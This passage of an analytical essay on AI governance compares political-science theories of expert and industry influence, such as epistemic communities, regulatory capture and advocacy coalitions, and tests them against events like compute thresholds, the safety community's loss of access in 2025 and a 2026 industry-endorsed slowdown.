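| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost America its race with China |
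| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for research, or supplying computing power that universities lack |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data while publicising good uses of AI |
| Status | 7 | Encouraging officials to defer to well-known technology executives |

Influence over the media also came up in seven interviews. Wei and colleagues cite two counts that indicate the scale of the first two channels. In one, industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. In the other, industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held on AI that year. These figures are evidence against accounts in which effective altruists dominate the advice that governments receive, though a count of meetings doesn't show who was persuasive.

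Capture theory differs from Haas's theory most clearly when experts and leading firms disagree. Haas expects uncertain officials to follow the experts at least some of the time, while capture theory predicts that the experts' proposal will fail or become harmless. When experts and firms agree, as they do over frontier safety frameworks, the outcome can't show which theory is right. One interviewee suggested that large companies like laws based on their existing practices because they can carry on as before while competitors have to catch up.

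Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy. Most feared rules would be too weak, and only three discussed the more familiar suspicion that companies would use strict rules to shut out competitors. The interviews are limited because Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of channels of influence before asking which mattered, contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and counted how many interviews raised each channel rather than measuring how much it changed policy. Kevin Wei was a fellow at RAND, which had helped draft parts of Biden's order and so was not a neutral observer of who influences AI policy.

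Their definition is also hard to apply because people disagree about the public interest. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

#### Advocacy coalitions

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed a theory of policy disputes that last a decade or more. In their theory, officials, researchers, lobbyists and journalists form rival coalitions around shared beliefs. Members hold some beliefs more firmly than others. A supporter of AI regulation will probably not give up her belief that frontier models could cause a catastrophe, but she may compromise on whether a compute threshold should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

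The theory predicts that coalitions will give up such details before their central aims, and that big policy changes will usually follow elections, crises or other outside shocks. Members of a coalition are more likely to explain away contrary evidence than to withdraw, as Haas's experts would. Sabatier and his colleagues also described a "devil shift", in which each side exaggerates the other's power and malice. The memo that blamed a small philanthropic movement for building an "AI-doom pipeline" is a good example.

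#### Instrument constituencies

In 2014, Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons proposed a different kind of group, based on their study of emissions trading, in which firms buy and sell permits to pollute. Economists, consultants, traders and officials had built careers on designing and running these markets. They did not have to agree about pollution, because each had a reason to want more emissions trading. They promoted it first for some pollutants and later for others.

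Voß and Simons call such people an instrument constituency. In AI policy, the obvious candidates are specialists in compute thresholds, model evaluations and audits. If the theory is right, they will look for new uses for their tool when its original justification weakens, and will fix its faults rather than abandon it. Haas would expect them to start from a problem and drop the tool if it didn't help.

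#### Shared visions of the future

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that stories about AI's future can limit what governments consider. They compared three texts: MIRI's account of the extinction risk, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on present harms. Each text presents the future as largely settled unless people adopt its remedy, whether that is global control, free markets or community action. A government that accepts one of these stories may never look for options outside all three.

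This theory predicts that a dominant vision will hide some options whichever experts have access, whereas Haas would expect the options to change when the experts do. But three texts can't represent three movements, and MIRI's position is far from typical of the safety community. DAIR also adds an option by insisting that people can refuse to build a technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't explain how these ideas reach policymakers. They cite better evidence from Bareis and Katzenbach, who read official strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four presented AI as inevitable and disruptive.

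### How well the theories fit

The table rates how well each theory fits three developments: the spread of compute thresholds, the safety community's loss of access in 2025, and the companies' endorsement of a slowdown in 2026. The ratings are judgements, and a theory that predicts very little can too easily avoid a poor rating.

| Theory | Distinctive prediction | Compute thresholds | Loss of access, 2025 | Slowdown endorsed, 2026 |
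|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Uncertain officials adopt experts' measures even when firms object | Good | Poor | Partial |
| Regulatory capture | Leading firms win when they disagree with experts | Partial | Good | Partial |
| Advocacy coalitions | Elections and shocks change policy; core beliefs persist | Partial | Good | Partial |
| Instrument constituencies | The tool survives changes in its justification | Good | Partial | Poor |
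| Shared visions | Some options stay out of sight whoever advises | Poor | Partial | Poor |

Haas's theory explains compute thresholds well because officials needed a way to decide which models to regulate and specialists had one ready. European negotiators adopted it even though Google objected. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies had also tried to weaken the AI Act by raising its thresholds. But the idea of an instrument constituency fits just as well, since the same measure served as a reporting trigger, a test of systemic risk and part of an export rule, and states added revenue tests to fix its shortcomings. Capture theory fits the European law poorly. It fits the American order better, because that order's threshold was high enough to spare every model already on sale. Visions of the future might explain why officials worried about large models, but not why they measured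 them by computing operations.

By January 2025 an election had removed much of the safety community's influence in government, although no new evidence had discredited its advice. This counts against Haas's theory, because he expected experts with government posts to keep their influence until a crisis cast doubt on them. Advocacy coalition theory easily explains the loss, since a rival coalition had taken office. Capture theory also explains it well, because many investors and chipmakers wanted lighter rules and got them. Voß and Simons might have predicted that compute thresholds would survive in state and European law after the thresholds' advocates lost the White House, but their theory doesn't explain the loss itself.

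No theory fits the companies' endorsement of a slowdown well. Haas was explaining how officials respond to experts, but the president rejected the idea. Capture theory can explain why firms would want a law that bound their competitors, but not why Anthropic delayed its own model first. The summer's break-ins were the kind of shock that can change policy in Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's theory, but it is hard to say which coalition Musk belonged to, because he supported restraint and opposed a regulator. The visions theory implies that a slowdown would stay off the agenda unless MIRI's vision had become dominant by then, so it fits either outcome and doesn't explain why this one happened.

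"Advocacy coalition" is therefore a better description of the AI safety community as a whole. The community has common aims and determined opponents, it includes donors and campaigners as well as researchers, and its access depended heavily on who won an election. Haas's term fits a smaller group within it, the specialists who developed compute thresholds and frontier regulation. They broadly agreed that more computing power tends to bring more capable and more dangerous models, and they had a policy to go with that belief. Their relation to the wider community resembles that of the Keynesians to economists in Haas's example.

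### What would tell the theories apart

*Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, and their later careers and writings would be the most useful evidence on compute thresholds. The original reasoning for the thresholds has weakened now that developers do more of their computing after training. If Haas is right, most of the authors should by now have qualified their support or moved to other measures. If they are an instrument constituency, they should be redesigning the threshold or proposing new uses for it. Sara Hooker's change of position fits Haas, but she is only one of the 24. Early drafts of Biden's order would help test capture theory by showing whether anyone proposed a lower threshold and whether companies had it raised.

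Capture and advocacy coalitions explain the events of 2025 about equally well, because investors who oppose regulation may do so from conviction, interest or both. A researcher could compare what officials and legislators said about AI before and after they received donations or bought shares. A change in their views after the money would favour capture, but if they had held the same views for years, the money probably went to people who already agreed. Byron Donalds supported state rules despite Leading the Future's spending on his behalf, which is weak evidence against the idea that donations buy positions.

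The best evidence on the slowdown would be what companies ask for in private. Wei and colleagues reported that many firms that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If Congress drafts a bill in 2027, lobbying records and proposed amendments could show whether the companies that endorsed restraint try to weaken the bill's limits on their own training. Resignation figures and internal surveys from the laboratories would help test Belfield's explanation that executives moved because they feared losing staff.
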